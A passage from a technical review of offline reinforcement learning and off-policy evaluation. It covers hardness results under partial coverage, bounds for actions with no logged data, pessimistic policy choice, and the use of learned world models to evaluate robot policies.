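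These figures are valid only if the assumption is true. In the clinic, treatment helped only severe patients. The fitted model would predict 0.7 for an untreated severe patient, when the truth is 0.3. It would put the value of treating nobody at 0.86, the same as current practice, when the true value is 0.78. It would also match the average of every group in the log exactly, so no test on the log could reveal the mistake.

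In one-step problems, the main requirement is realizability, which means that the set of functions the model can represent (its class) includes the right one. In problems with a sequence of decisions, a learning method can fail even when realizability holds. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showing that fitted Q-evaluation can diverge even with unlimited data and a one-parameter class that contains the right function.

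A two-state example shows how this happens. State A always leads to state B, and B always leads to itself. All rewards are zero, so both true values are zero. The model predicts θ for A and 2θ for B, which is exactly right when θ = 0. The log contains both states equally often. In each round, the new target for both states is γ × 2θ, and the best fit to those targets multiplies θ by 1.2γ. With γ = 0.95, the error grows by 14% per round, or about 700-fold in 50 rounds.

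The problem is that the model can't represent each round's targets, which are equal for A and B, because it always predicts twice as much for B. Bellman completeness rules this out by requiring the class to contain the update of every function in it. This condition is awkward to rely on because, unlike realizability, it can break when a model is made more flexible, since the added functions need their own updates in the class too.

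Feature coverage also helps much less when decisions are made in sequence. Che cites a proof that the number of records needed to learn a good policy can grow as (d/2)^H, where d is the number of features and H the number of steps, even if the log covers every feature and the function class contains the value function of every policy. With 20 features and 10 steps, (d/2)^H is 10 billion.

### Good coverage and the right class are not enough

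The two-state example shows only that one algorithm fails. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that concentrability and realizability together are not enough for any algorithm to learn efficiently, meaning from a number of records that doesn't grow with the number of states. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) proved the conjecture.

Their proof uses a problem with only one real decision. At the start, action 1 gives a known reward of 3/8, ignoring discounting. Action 2 leads at random to one of many intermediate states, and from there to X, which pays 1, or to Y, which pays nothing. The log also contains other intermediate states that no policy can reach from the start. Those lead to Y or to a further state, Z. The learner has to decide which of two kinds of world produced the log:

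| | World 1 | World 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intermediate states that action 2 can reach | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a reachable state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unreachable state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Logged moves from intermediate states that end in X | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Logged moves from intermediate states that end in Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Value of action 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Value of action 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

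Action 1 is better in World 1 and action 2 is better in World 2, but the logged moves have the same frequencies in both. Telling the worlds apart requires knowing which intermediate states are reachable. A record of action 2 leading to a particular state shows that the state is reachable, but each record covers only one transition, and the log probably has no record of what happened next from that state. If there are a million intermediate states, 100 random records of intermediate states have only about a 0.5% chance of including the same state twice.

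The value function doesn't help either. Foster and colleagues set the reward in Z to 1/3 in World 1 and 1 in World 2, so that all intermediate states in a world have the same value. Seeing the reward in Z would identify the world, but the log has no records of it. Concentrability allows this gap because no policy reaches Z.

In this problem the concentrability coefficient is at most 16 for every policy, and the class contains only two functions, one of which is correct. Even so, the number of records needed grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, whereas a learner who could act would only need to try action 2 a few times. The number of states doubles with each yes-or-no finding. With 48 findings there are 2⁴⁸ possible states, and the proof rules out reliable learning from fewer than about 3,300 records. With 96 findings, the figure is about 215 million.

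A log full of unreachable states is arguably artificial, but it can occur. Che gives the example of a cleaning robot whose data include episodes that began with someone placing it on a shelf. Foster and colleagues also proved that, for logs that real policies could produce, the number of records must grow either with the number of states or exponentially with the coverage coefficient or the effective length of the sequence.

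That left open whether complete trajectories would help, since they show what followed each state. Jia and colleagues showed that complete trajectories may not help with evaluating a policy. They constructed problems in which the concentrability coefficient grows only as the cube of the number of steps, but the number of trajectories needed grows exponentially. The coefficient that matters in their analysis is the one computed after merging all states to which the model class assigns the same values. If the class doesn't distinguish two states and each appears only once in the log, the learner can do no better than treat them as one. The merged states may be poorly covered even when the original states are well covered.

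### What restores the guarantees

These worst-case results show that some problems are intractable even with good coverage, but they don't show that problems based on typical hospital logs are intractable. Foster and colleagues discuss the first four conditions in this table, and Che discusses the fifth. Each condition makes efficient learning or evaluation possible.

| Added condition | What it requires |
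| --- | --- |
| Bellman completeness | Updating any function in the class gives another function in the class |
| Stronger coverage | The log covers every state that could follow any state-action pair, even an unreachable one |
| A class of weights, for evaluation | A second class contains the true ratios between the target policy's visits and the log's |
| Deterministic transitions | An action in a given state always has the same result |
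| Complete trajectories and shared features | The same features can express the value function of every policy, and the log covers all policies |

The stronger coverage condition would require the log in the two-world example to include Z, and Z's reward would reveal the answer. All of these conditions except the second and fourth concern what a class of functions can represent, which an analyst has to judge from knowledge of the problem.

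Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) proved in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that a learner may fail to find a good policy even if the class is complete and the log covers the best policy well. In their example, one of two starting actions leads to a state where the logged action is best. The other leads to a state where one of two untested actions is best, and the learner can't tell which from the log. The starting actions' immediate rewards differ by only a small amount Δ, so the learner may need about 1/Δ² records to tell them apart. The learner can therefore narrow the value function down to a few candidates and still not know which policy is safe to use. Liu and colleagues restore the guarantee by, for example, assuming a clear gap between the best and second-best actions, or using an objective that penalises departures from a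 reference policy.

### A log that visits every state but misses the target's path

All of this assumes that the log records the full state. Often part of the state is hidden, and the logger chooses actions based on what happened earlier. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) shows how misleading coverage can be in that case.

An agent moves along a grid with two lanes that look identical. At each step it can continue in its lane, pass through an upper gate that puts it in lane 0, or a lower gate that puts it in lane 1. At the end, it receives a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 in lane 0 and 3/4 in lane 1, and otherwise nothing. Two possible worlds differ only in which lane the agent enters if its first action is to continue. The target policy always continues, so its value is 1/4 in one world and 3/4 in the other.

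The logger picks its first action at random, with equal probabilities. After that, its choice depends on the last gate it used:

| Last gate used | Continue | Upper gate | Lower gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Upper | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Lower | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

By the usual measures, this log has excellent coverage. Every action always has a probability of at least 1/6, and after the first step the agent is in each lane at least a third of the time. But once the agent passes through a gate, its lane depends only on the last gate it used, in both worlds. Everything that follows has the same distribution in both, so the episode carries no information about where the first "continue" led. Only episodes in which the logger never used a gate are informative. For a horizon of H steps, their share is

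p = (1/3) × (2/3)^(H−2)

Jajoo calculated how many episodes the best possible estimator needs to get within 1/8 of the true value 90% of the time. The last column multiplies that number by p.

| Horizon | Informative episodes | Episodes needed | Expected number of informative ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 in 7 | 43 | 6.4 |
| 8 | 1 in 34 | 219 | 6.4 |
| 12 | 1 in 173 | 1,110 | 6.4 |
| 16 | 1 in 876 | 5,618 | 6.4 |
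| 20 | 1 in 4,434 | 28,441 | 6.4 |
| 24 | 1 in 22,445 | 143,982 | 6.4 |

The estimator needs between six and seven informative episodes at every horizon, but these become rarer in the log as the horizon grows. Simulation results were consistent with this, with failure rates between 8.6% and 10.2% at these sizes. A different algorithm wouldn't help, because this estimator is already optimal and is given a full description of both candidate worlds. With data from the target policy, seven episodes would be enough at any horizon. If the log recorded the agent's lane at the second step, four would be enough.

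The example settles a question from Zhang and Jiang's *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs* (2025). A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a sequence of decisions in which the true state is hidden. Zhang and Jiang studied two conditions that might make evaluation possible. The first is that the histories in the log cover all the hidden states, and the second is that what happens next helps to reveal the current hidden state.

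They first showed that these conditions are not enough for methods that evaluate the target policy only on histories in the log. Two policies might differ only after a long run of identical actions that the log doesn't contain, and such methods can't distinguish them even when given an exact model of the world. A method that fits a model of the world and runs the target policy inside it avoids this problem. Zhang and Jiang proved that this method works efficiently if the logger's actions don't depend on history, or if each single observation helps to reveal the hidden state. They conjectured that it would fail if the logger's actions depend on history and only longer stretches of the future are revealing. Jajoo's gridworld proves the conjecture for their definition of revealing, which averages over the logger's past. The gridworld does not rule out success under a stricter definition that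 applies to each history separately.

Coverage looks good in the gridworld because the logger uses history. After an upper gate, the logger tends to choose the upper gate again, so its later actions help reveal the agent's lane, and the log passes the second condition. If the logger had ignored history, its actions would have revealed nothing about the lane, and the log would have failed that condition at long horizons. The lane alone is also an incomplete state, because an agent that has never used a gate and one that has just used the upper gate may be in the same lane, but the logger treats them differently. Once the state includes the last gate used, the problem becomes visible, because the share of the log in the state "no gate yet" shrinks by a third with every step.

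A hospital log could have the same gap. Suppose a drug works only if patients take it without interruption, and doctors often pause and restart it. The log might contain thousands of days on the drug and thousands off it, at every stage of the illness, but almost no uninterrupted courses.

Coverage therefore has to mean that enough records would have looked different if the target policy's value had been different. In the clinic, one row in 100 gives information about how severe patients fare without treatment. In the gridworld at horizon 24, one episode in 22,445 gives information about the target's value. In the two-world problem, that information comes only from combining records that involve the same state. An analyst can check coverage by writing down two models of the world that both fit the log but give the target policy different values, simulating the logger in each, and counting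 the records needed to tell them apart.

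## What can be said about actions with no data

If the invented clinic's doctors had treated every severe patient, no amount of logging would show how severe patients do without treatment. But the log would still limit how much that unknown outcome could matter.

### Limits from the range of the outcome

Mild patients are 80% of the clinic's cases and score 0.9 on average without treatment. If m is the unknown average score of severe patients without treatment, the value of treating nobody is

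V = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × m = 0.72 + 0.2m

Health scores lie between 0 and 1, so m does too, and V must lie between 0.72 and 0.92. Economists call this a Manski bound, after Charles Manski, who published bounds of this kind in 1990. In general,

width = (highest outcome − lowest outcome) × (share of cases in which the target policy takes an uncovered action)

Current practice scores 0.86, which is inside the interval, so we can't tell from the log alone whether treating nobody would be better. It would be better only if m exceeded 0.7, the average score of severe patients with treatment. Doctors who are confident that treatment does severe patients no harm on average can rule that out. The upper limit then falls to 0.86, so treating nobody can't be an improvement, even though its value is still uncertain by 0.14.

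Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, apply the same reasoning to the average effect of a treatment. In the clinic, that effect lies between −0.06 and 0.14. If treatment had also raised mild patients' scores from 0.8 to 0.9, the range would be 0.02 to 0.22, so the clinic would know that treatment helps on average even though it had never left a severe patient untreated. Manski's original bounds also allow for unrecorded confounders, and they always include zero for an average effect.

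The same method is useful when coverage is thin rather than absent. Susmann and colleagues treat any action with a propensity below a threshold as if the log had no data on it. This widens the bound by the share of patients affected, but it removes the largest weights. In one of their simulations, a tenth of the patients had less than a 2% chance of receiving one of the two options. Overall, in simulations with such thin coverage, the bounds gave shorter intervals than a standard doubly robust estimate, and the intervals contained the true effect more often. An analyst who tries many thresholds and keeps the narrowest interval has to use a wider margin to account for the search. With 162 combinations of settings, the margin rose from 1.96 to about 2.1 standard errors.

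### Assuming that outcomes change smoothly

An analyst can narrow the interval by assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, write μ(x) for the average outcome of an action in state x and assume that

|μ(x1) − μ(x2)| ≤ L × d(x1, x2)

where d is a distance between states and L limits how fast the average can change. Every covered state xj then limits the average in an uncovered state x:

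μ(xj) − L × d(x, xj) ≤ μ(x) ≤ μ(xj) + L × d(x, xj)

The analyst keeps the tightest bounds for each uncovered case, averages them, and adds the ordinary estimate for the covered cases. Khan and colleagues prove that no tighter bounds follow from the assumption.

Suppose the clinic records severity on a scale from 0 to 1. Mild patients are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, and their average score without treatment falls steadily from 1 to 0.8. Half of the severe patients have a severity of 0.7 and half 0.9, so they are 0.2 and 0.4 away from the nearest covered patients. With L = 1, the average score without treatment is between 0.6 and 1 for the patients at 0.7 and between 0.4 and 1 for those at 0.9, so m is between 0.5 and 1.

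| L | Severe patients' average without treatment | Value of treating nobody |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.68 to 0.92 | 0.856 to 0.904 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.76 to 0.92 |
| No limit | 0 to 1 | 0.72 to 0.92 |

The smallest L that fits the covered patients is 0.4, because their scores fall by 0.2 over a distance of 0.5. But severe patients in this clinic average 0.3 without treatment, so the true value is 0.78, which only the last two rows contain. Patients may deteriorate faster beyond the point where doctors always intervene, and this may be why doctors treat all of them.

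Khan and colleagues therefore treat the slope in the covered data as a minimum for L. Choosing a higher value requires outside knowledge, such as records from a hospital that left some severe patients untreated. The measure of distance between patients also needs justification, because outcomes might change gradually with blood pressure but jump when an organ fails. In data with very many variables, most patients are far apart, which makes the limits loose.

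They recommend working backwards from the decision to the L it would require, instead of committing to one L. In the clinic, the lower limit on the value of treating nobody is 0.88 − 0.06L for small L. Current practice has a value of 0.86, and the lower limit reaches that only if L is at most 1/3. The data on covered patients already rule out an L that small, so no defensible L can guarantee that treating nobody would be as good as current practice.

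Khan and colleagues tested the method on a log from Yahoo's front page, which displayed featured articles at random in May 2009. They took an hour of data and discarded records to imitate a more selective policy, which showed only the more promising half of the articles to users who seemed unlikely to click. They then estimated the click rates of policies that restricted fewer users, for which 4.3% to 16.8% of cases lacked coverage. With L = 1, the intervals were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than Manski bounds. The improvement was greatest when the uncovered users were most like the covered ones. A model's direct predictions overestimated the click rates. For larger values of L, the bounds consistently overlapped the 95% interval calculated from the random data.

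Their other test, on a classification dataset, shows that more data can reveal when L is too small. With L = 1 and at least 3,000 records, the fitted model always violated the assumption within the covered region, so the method gave no interval. With L = 5, the intervals contained the true value, to within 0.01, in 98.4% of runs with 10,000 records but only 70.6% of runs with 1,000. Even the Manski bounds contained it, to within 0.01, in only 75% of runs with 1,000 records. These limits ignore random error in the covered part of the estimate, so they aren't confidence intervals.

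Other assumptions can replace the interval with a single number. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) shows that an average effect can be recovered even if a large share of patients lack coverage, under weaker restrictions than the linearity earlier work assumed.

### Dropping the uncovered cases

Trimming the clinic's data would leave only mild patients, for whom treatment has no effect. The resulting estimate of zero is correct for mild patients, but the average effect over all patients is 0.08, and all of it comes from the severe ones. Susmann and colleagues object that trimming no longer answers the original question, and that it can be hard to say which patients the new estimate describes.

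Some alternatives change the question less abruptly. Overlap weighting multiplies each patient's contribution by π0(1 − π0), which is largest when doctors are evenly divided and zero when they always do the same thing. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* (2025) recommends these weighted averages where coverage may fail, because estimates of the overall effect may be uninformative. An analyst can also ask what would happen if doctors doubled every patient's odds of going untreated. A severe patient's odds are zero and would stay zero when doubled, so the calculation needs no data on untreated severe patients.

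These are sensible questions for a clinic that wants to adjust decisions its doctors already make differently. In this clinic, however, the estimated effect of withholding treatment would again be zero under both methods, and someone could easily read that as a finding about all patients.

### Restricting actions, filling in outcomes or restricting policies

Gaps in a log are more dangerous when an algorithm is searching for the best policy. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, show that ordinary weighting treats every uncovered action as if its outcome were zero, so the effect of a gap depends on how outcomes are scored. With health scores from 0 to 1, weighting estimates the value of treating nobody at 0.72, the lower Manski limit. If the clinic subtracted 1 from every score, so that outcomes ran from −1 to 0, the estimate would be −0.08, which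 is 0.92 on the original scale, the upper limit. The algorithm would therefore avoid untried actions when scores run from 0 to 1 and favor them when scores run from −1 to 0.

Sachdeva and colleagues compared three remedies on two datasets with known rewards. In one, each action assigned a label to a picture, and the right label earned a reward of 1. In the other, they turned credit-card records into a choice among eight actions. They created gaps in the data by removing every action that the logging policy had less than a 1% chance of choosing.

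Restricting the actions means forbidding any action that the logger never took in that state. This eliminates the bias from missing data, but it performed poorly and improved least with more data. The researchers suspect that it often excluded the best action. It also takes a lot of computation, because the new system has to rerun the old policy on every case to find out which actions are allowed.

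Another remedy is to fill in the missing outcomes. The conservative version assumes the lowest possible reward, and it did somewhat better than forbidding the actions. Filling them in with a regression model's predictions usually did better still, and the doubly robust estimator, which also uses these predictions, did well on both datasets. But when the researchers trained the regression on fewer inputs, these methods performed substantially worse.

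The third remedy limits how often a policy may take uncovered actions. If κ is the largest share allowed, the value of any permitted policy is uncertain by at most κ times the range of outcomes. With κ = 0.05, the clinic could consider leaving a quarter of its severe patients untreated. An analyst can estimate the uncovered share without rerunning the old policy by subtracting the average importance weight from 1.

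This remedy worked well on both datasets and didn't depend on a regression model. On the image dataset, accuracy fell only from 88.4% to 84.7% as the share of uncovered actions rose from 43% to 81%. Sachdeva and colleagues recommend the remedy for practical use, especially if the outcome model may be wrong. In medicine, though, a small κ does not by itself make a policy safe, because all the permitted risk can fall on a few patients.

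### Borrowing from similar actions

When an online shop adds a product, it has no data on how any customer responds to it, but it knows the product's colour, type and price. Felicioni, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Deficient Support Using Side Information*, study two ways to use such features. Suppose the new product is a red shirt, and that 4% of customers buy a blue shirt when the shop displays one, 2% buy blue trousers and 3% buy red trousers. If colour and type contribute separately to sales, red adds one percentage point compared with blue, so 5% should buy the red shirt. This additive method needs data on every feature but not on every combination of features.

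The similarity method instead assumes that an uncovered action's average reward is a weighted average of the rewards of covered actions, with more weight on similar ones. If the method gives 60% of the weight to a shirt that 4% of customers buy and 40% to one that 3% buy, the new shirt's estimated purchase rate is 3.6%.

Felicioni and colleagues tested both methods on data from a fashion site that had displayed 80 products at random. For each kind of customer, they deleted the records of 10% to 90% of the products, estimated the value of a second policy, and compared the estimate with that policy's own log. The table shows the average squared error in the worst 30% of runs, divided by the lowest such error in the same column.

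| Method | 10% of products missing | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-normalised weighting | 5.22 | 2.78 | 4.11 | 6.72 |
| Outcome model | 3.60 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.73 |
| Additive features | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.39 | 7.29 |
| Similarity | 2.96 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The additive method was the most accurate until so many products were missing that some features probably lacked coverage too. The test was favourable to both methods because the researchers deleted products at random, so the missing ones resembled the rest, whereas a real shop avoids products it expects to sell badly.

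Earlier states can also provide coverage. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) calculates weights from a past state instead of the current one. Among patients who looked alike a month ago, some may now be severe and always treated, while others may be mild and often untreated. The method requires the outcome model's error to be the same for both groups, given the same past state and action. Nobody could check this in the clinic, because no severe patient goes untreated.

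London and Joachims (2020), in *Offline Policy Evaluation with New Arms*, treat new actions as a problem of domain adaptation, the study of models that learn from one population and make predictions about another. They show that a doubly robust estimate's bias is at most the outcome model's average error on new actions, weighted by how often the target policy takes them. Their bound on the outcome model's error includes a term called the discrepancy. This is the largest difference, over all pairs of candidate models, between how much the two models disagree on the logged actions and how much they disagree on the target policy's actions.

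In the clinic, one candidate could be the earlier model, which assumes the same treatment effect for everyone and predicts 0.7 for severe patients without treatment. A second model, in which treatment helps only severe patients, fits the log equally well but predicts 0.3. The discrepancy is therefore at least 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, which an analyst can calculate without any outcomes for the new action. If the analyst leaves out the second model, the discrepancy may look small. The error then appears in another term of the limit, which measures how well the best candidate could fit both populations, and the analyst can't estimate that term from the log.

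London and Joachims suggest reweighting the training data to reduce the discrepancy. This is awkward if the outcome model will also be used to choose the policy, because the model and the policy then depend on each other. London and Joachims propose training the model for a stand-in policy that already uses the new actions.

### Choosing by the lower limit

One way to apply pessimism is to choose the action or policy with the highest lower limit rather than the highest estimate. Suppose a hospital has given an old treatment to 10,000 patients, and 70% recovered (95% interval: 69% to 71%). The choice between the old treatment and a new one depends on how many patients have tried the new one.

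| Recoveries with the new treatment | Estimate | 95% interval | Pessimistic choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No patients yet | none | 0% to 100% | old |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% | old |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% | new |

This protects the hospital from a treatment that did well by luck in a few patients. Suppose every lower limit is valid, and call the chosen action â and the truly best one a*. The value of â is at least its own lower limit, which is at least the lower limit of a*. Therefore

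V(a*) − V(â) ≤ V(a*) − (lower limit of a*)

Pessimistic methods can succeed under single-policy concentrability because the hospital's loss depends only on how well the data cover the best action. The guarantee fails if an unrecorded confounder has shifted the data, because the interval may then be narrow and exclude the true value.

Bounds based on smoothness can also supply the lower limits. Ben-Michael and colleagues used cautious limits of this kind to choose policies. Khan and colleagues later compared that method with their own and found that its intervals were 43% to 58% wider, which makes them less suitable for estimating a given policy's value.

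Pessimism can entrench past practice. If doctors never try a treatment, its lower limit is zero, so the rule rejects it and the next log has no data on it either. But the rule favours well-documented actions, which need not be the customary ones. In the last row of the table, it chooses a treatment with a hundredth as many records as the old one. Evidence from similar actions or other hospitals can also raise a lower limit. A hospital can use lower limits to decide which treatments to adopt and upper limits to decide which to test. The new treatment, with 8 recoveries in 10 patients, has an upper limit of 94%, so it is a good candidate for a trial.

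The objection is stronger when current practice is bad. If treated severe patients in the clinic averaged 0.1, a pessimistic rule would still treat them, because 0.1 is higher than the lower limit of zero for untreated patients. Yet stopping treatment could lower their average by at most 0.1 and might raise it by as much as 0.9. A rule that minimises the largest possible regret would stop treatment, though a small trial would be better than either rule. With the clinic's actual average of 0.7, stopping treatment could lower the average by as much as 0.7 and raise it by at most 0.3, so both rules would continue treatment.

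## Testing policies inside a learned simulator

The methods so far reweight logged outcomes or predict the missing ones directly. An analyst can instead let the target policy act inside a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from a state and an action. Most of this work concerns robots, whose policies are neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction such as "stack the cups" into arm movements. Trials on real robots are slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work.

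### How a simulated trial works

A simulated trial starts from a real observation, such as an image of a table from each of the robot's cameras. The policy chooses a short series of movements. The world model generates the video the cameras would record if the robot made those movements, and the policy receives the generated images as its next observation. The policy and world model alternate until the task ends, and a person or a trained classifier judges from the video whether the robot succeeded. The policy's estimated value is the share of simulated trials that succeed.

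This calculation uses no propensities and doesn't multiply weights from step to step. An analyst can run as many trials as computing time allows, but extra trials reduce only the random error, not the error from a faulty world model.

Coverage matters as much as before, but gaps are harder to notice. Large importance weights indicate thin coverage, whereas a world model can produce a sharp, believable video of an action that never appeared in its training data.

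The simulator also has to supply every input the policy uses. Many robot policies read the arm's joint positions as well as images. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained the world model in *ProWorld* to predict those positions too. A simpler option is to feed the policy's last command back to it as the new position, but this assumes that the arm always reaches the commanded position.

### Why failed actions look successful

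Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations by skilled operators. To pick up a cup, an operator closes the gripper when its fingers are on either side of the cup and then lifts, so the cup rises in nearly every record. A model can fit these records by learning that cups rise after grippers close, without learning that the fingers have to be in the right place. Held-out demonstrations won't reveal the mistake, because the operators positioned the gripper correctly in those too. A policy that closes the gripper two centimetres to the left of the cup may then appear to pick it up in the model.

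Wang and colleagues call this an "interaction hallucination". To see how it affects a success rate, let s be a policy's true success rate, h the share of real failures that the simulator turns into successes, and m the share of real successes that it turns into failures. Then

simulated success rate = s(1 − m) + (1 − s)h = h + (1 − h − m)s

Bad policies gain the most because they have more failures that the simulator can wrongly score as successes. If it scores 20% of real failures as successes (h = 20%) and 5% of real successes as failures (m = 5%), a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time scores 27.5%, while one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 87.5%.

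The simulator still ranks policies correctly if h and m are the same for all of them and add up to less than 1. If h or m differs between policies, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose policy A succeeds in 50% of trials and narrowly misses the object in the rest, and the simulator predicts success for half of those misses. Policy B succeeds in 60% of trials and picks up the wrong object in the rest, which the simulator always predicts correctly. A would score 75% and B 60%, so the simulator would rank the worse policy first.

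Wang and colleagues measured the effect of adding failures to the training data. They replayed successful runs in a conventional physics simulator, pushed the arm slightly off course before the gripper closed, and kept the runs in which the arm failed to lift the object. These runs made up 10% of the data they used to adapt the world model to the test robot. They then compared success rates in the world model with real success rates for three policies on four tasks and fitted a line to the 12 points.

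| Training data | Fitted line for a real rate of x% | Simulated rate if the real rate is 10% | If it is 80% | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without added failures | 0.76x + 18.41 | 26% | 79% | 0.93 |
| With added failures | 0.82x + 10.53 | 19% | 76% | 0.95 |

If h and m were the same for every policy and task, these lines would correspond to an h of about 18% without the failures and 11% with them. This is a substantial drop in false successes, but the correlation hardly changed. Correlation measures how closely the points follow a rising straight line, so it can be perfect even if every simulated rate is 20 points too high. The added failures were missed grasps, so they may help less with other mistakes, such as knocking an object over.

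### Actions that experts would not take

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, introduced a test called WorldEcho, which compares a world model's video with what the same actions really do. It has 1,750 queries over 50 tasks. Each query consists of a starting scene and a series of actions of one of five kinds:

| Kind of query | Where the actions come from |
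| --- | --- |
| Demonstrated action | The expert's own actions in that scene |
| Cross-state replay | An expert's actions from a different starting scene |
| Local perturbation | The expert's actions with small changes |
| Policy rollout | A trained policy's choices |
| Feasible-space sampling | The whole range of movements the robot could make |

The researchers found the true result of each series by replaying it from the same starting scene in RoboTwin, a physics simulator, and they kept the failures as well as the successes. A hospital can't do this because it can't return a patient to the same starting condition.

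WorldEcho first checks that a video is usable, with a clear picture, smooth motion, intact arms and a visible gripper. Another model then recovers the gripper's path from the video, and the test measures how far this path is from the true one in position and angle. An unusable video receives a fixed penalty instead.

Chen and colleagues trained six world models only on expert demonstrations and then tested them. All six did worse on non-expert actions. The combined error rose by 0.022 to 0.048 m, the path error alone by 0.010 to 0.035 m, and the share of unusable videos by 3.5 to 7.2 percentage points.

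The combined score depends on the penalty for unusable videos, which the published averages imply is about 0.3 m. For example, after wider training, Cosmos-Predict2.5 had the lowest path error of the eight models in the final comparison, but it came sixth on the combined score because 11% of its videos were unusable.

Adding the four non-expert kinds of action to the training demonstrations reduced the combined error over all queries by 19% to 48%, depending on the model. The best of the six models improved from 0.031 to 0.024 m, and the worst from 0.099 to 0.080 m. The added data contained the same kinds of action as the test, so this result supports collecting data on the actions a policy is likely to take. It doesn't show how the models would handle a kind of action missing from both the training data and the test.

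In a smaller experiment on ten tasks, wider data reduced the error from 0.035 to 0.026 m. Chen and colleagues then added training on pairs of runs that began in the same scene with different actions. Training the model to reproduce the difference between the two results reduced the error to 0.021 m. Only the action differs within a pair, so a model can't do well by predicting what usually happens in that scene.

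### Getting the outcome right as well as the movement

WorldEcho's path error measures the robot arm's motion, but a video can show the arm moving exactly as commanded while a cup rises untouched. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of problem in an early version of its own world model. That version followed altered actions more accurately than the four competing models tested, but 48% of its videos of those actions contained an implausible interaction between the robot and an object.

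The researchers had made the altered actions by changing where a recorded movement ended, so they had no recording of the true result. But people can often spot an impossible video without knowing the correct outcome, so annotators labelled about 45,000 generated videos for defects in the robot, the objects and their interaction. The team trained a second model to detect these defects, then used its scores as rewards so that the world model would learn to avoid them. In 160 test cases, the share of videos with implausible interactions fell from 48% to 6%. The best competitor, GE-Sim 2.0, had 7.5%, a difference of only two videos.

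A video can look believable and still show the wrong outcome, such as a cup staying on the table when the gripper would really have caught it. Li and colleagues therefore also compared predicted success rates with known ones. They used 240 action sequences from four policies on three two-armed tasks, each at two levels of difficulty, and took the true outcomes from RoboTwin.

| | Baseline world model | DreamTrue |
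| --- | --- | --- |
| Average error in the success rate | 12.92 points | 7.08 points |
| Fitted success rate for a policy that never succeeds | 8.7% | −0.9% |

DreamTrue's average bias was +0.42 points, or one success too many in 240 runs, because its overestimates and underestimates almost cancelled out. Its average absolute error was 7.08 points. With ten runs in each of the 24 combinations of task, difficulty and policy, this means that the success counts were off by 17 runs in total.

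This test was easier than a deployment on real robots would be. Li and colleagues had also trained the world model on RoboTwin data. The policies supplied their actions in advance, so they never had to react to a mistake in a generated video.

### When the policy reacts to generated images

*OSCAR* (Wu and Gao, 2026) distinguishes open-loop tests, which use prerecorded actions, from closed-loop tests, in which the policy responds to the generated images. A closed-loop test is closer to real use, but small errors can build up because each generated image affects the next action. Ma and colleagues measured how far generated videos drifted from real recordings over 40 seconds. One model's score for matching the recording (its signal-to-noise ratio) fell from 14.1 to 6.9 decibels. Another model averaged 13.4 decibels over the last eight seconds, which rose to 17.4 when it was given a memory of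 the first frame and earlier events.

A learned simulator can produce good-looking video and still predict the wrong outcome. Ma and colleagues had people score simulated runs mainly by whether the outcome matched the real one, and secondarily by video quality. Across models, these scores had a correlation of 0.88 with how recognisable objects stayed, but −0.45 with how steady the background looked. For example, a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly steady background but ignores every action.

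About half of the benchmark consists of runs by robot policies, including failed ones, so a model that always predicts success loses points. But the score counts false successes and false failures equally, so it can't measure optimistic bias.

Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026), in *SC3-Eval*, separated errors in the world model's video from errors that arise when the policy reacts to that video. They ran each trial three times from the same starting conditions: on a real robot, in the world model with the real run's actions, and in the world model with the policy choosing the actions. Annotators scored the runs without knowing which was which. The seven policies had to clear a table, either in the usual way or in a variant that swapped where the objects should go and was absent from the training data.

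| Task | Correlation, fixed actions | Ranking error, fixed actions | Correlation, policy reacting | Ranking error, policy reacting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | 0.959 | 0.018 | 0.984 | 0.022 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.962 | 0.022 | 0.870 | 0.171 |

For each result, the ranking error finds the others that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it and takes the largest real gap between it and any of them. It then averages these gaps over all results. On the unfamiliar task, the average was 17 percentage points when the policy reacted to the images. The test with fixed actions did not reveal this problem. Correlation can't detect a uniform bias, although Tseng and colleagues describe it as a measure of absolute calibration.

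Tseng and colleagues' model can also work in reverse, estimating from a video which actions the robot took. If these differ too much from the actions the policy chose, the simulation stops. This check is useful for catching videos in which the arm doesn't move as commanded, but it would probably miss a false grasp, because the arm in such a video does follow the commands.

### Simulating the world of a language-model agent

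A language-model agent reads text, such as a web page, and replies with an action, such as a search or a click. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained a world model called ADWM on logged runs and used it to evaluate agents that had produced none of those runs.

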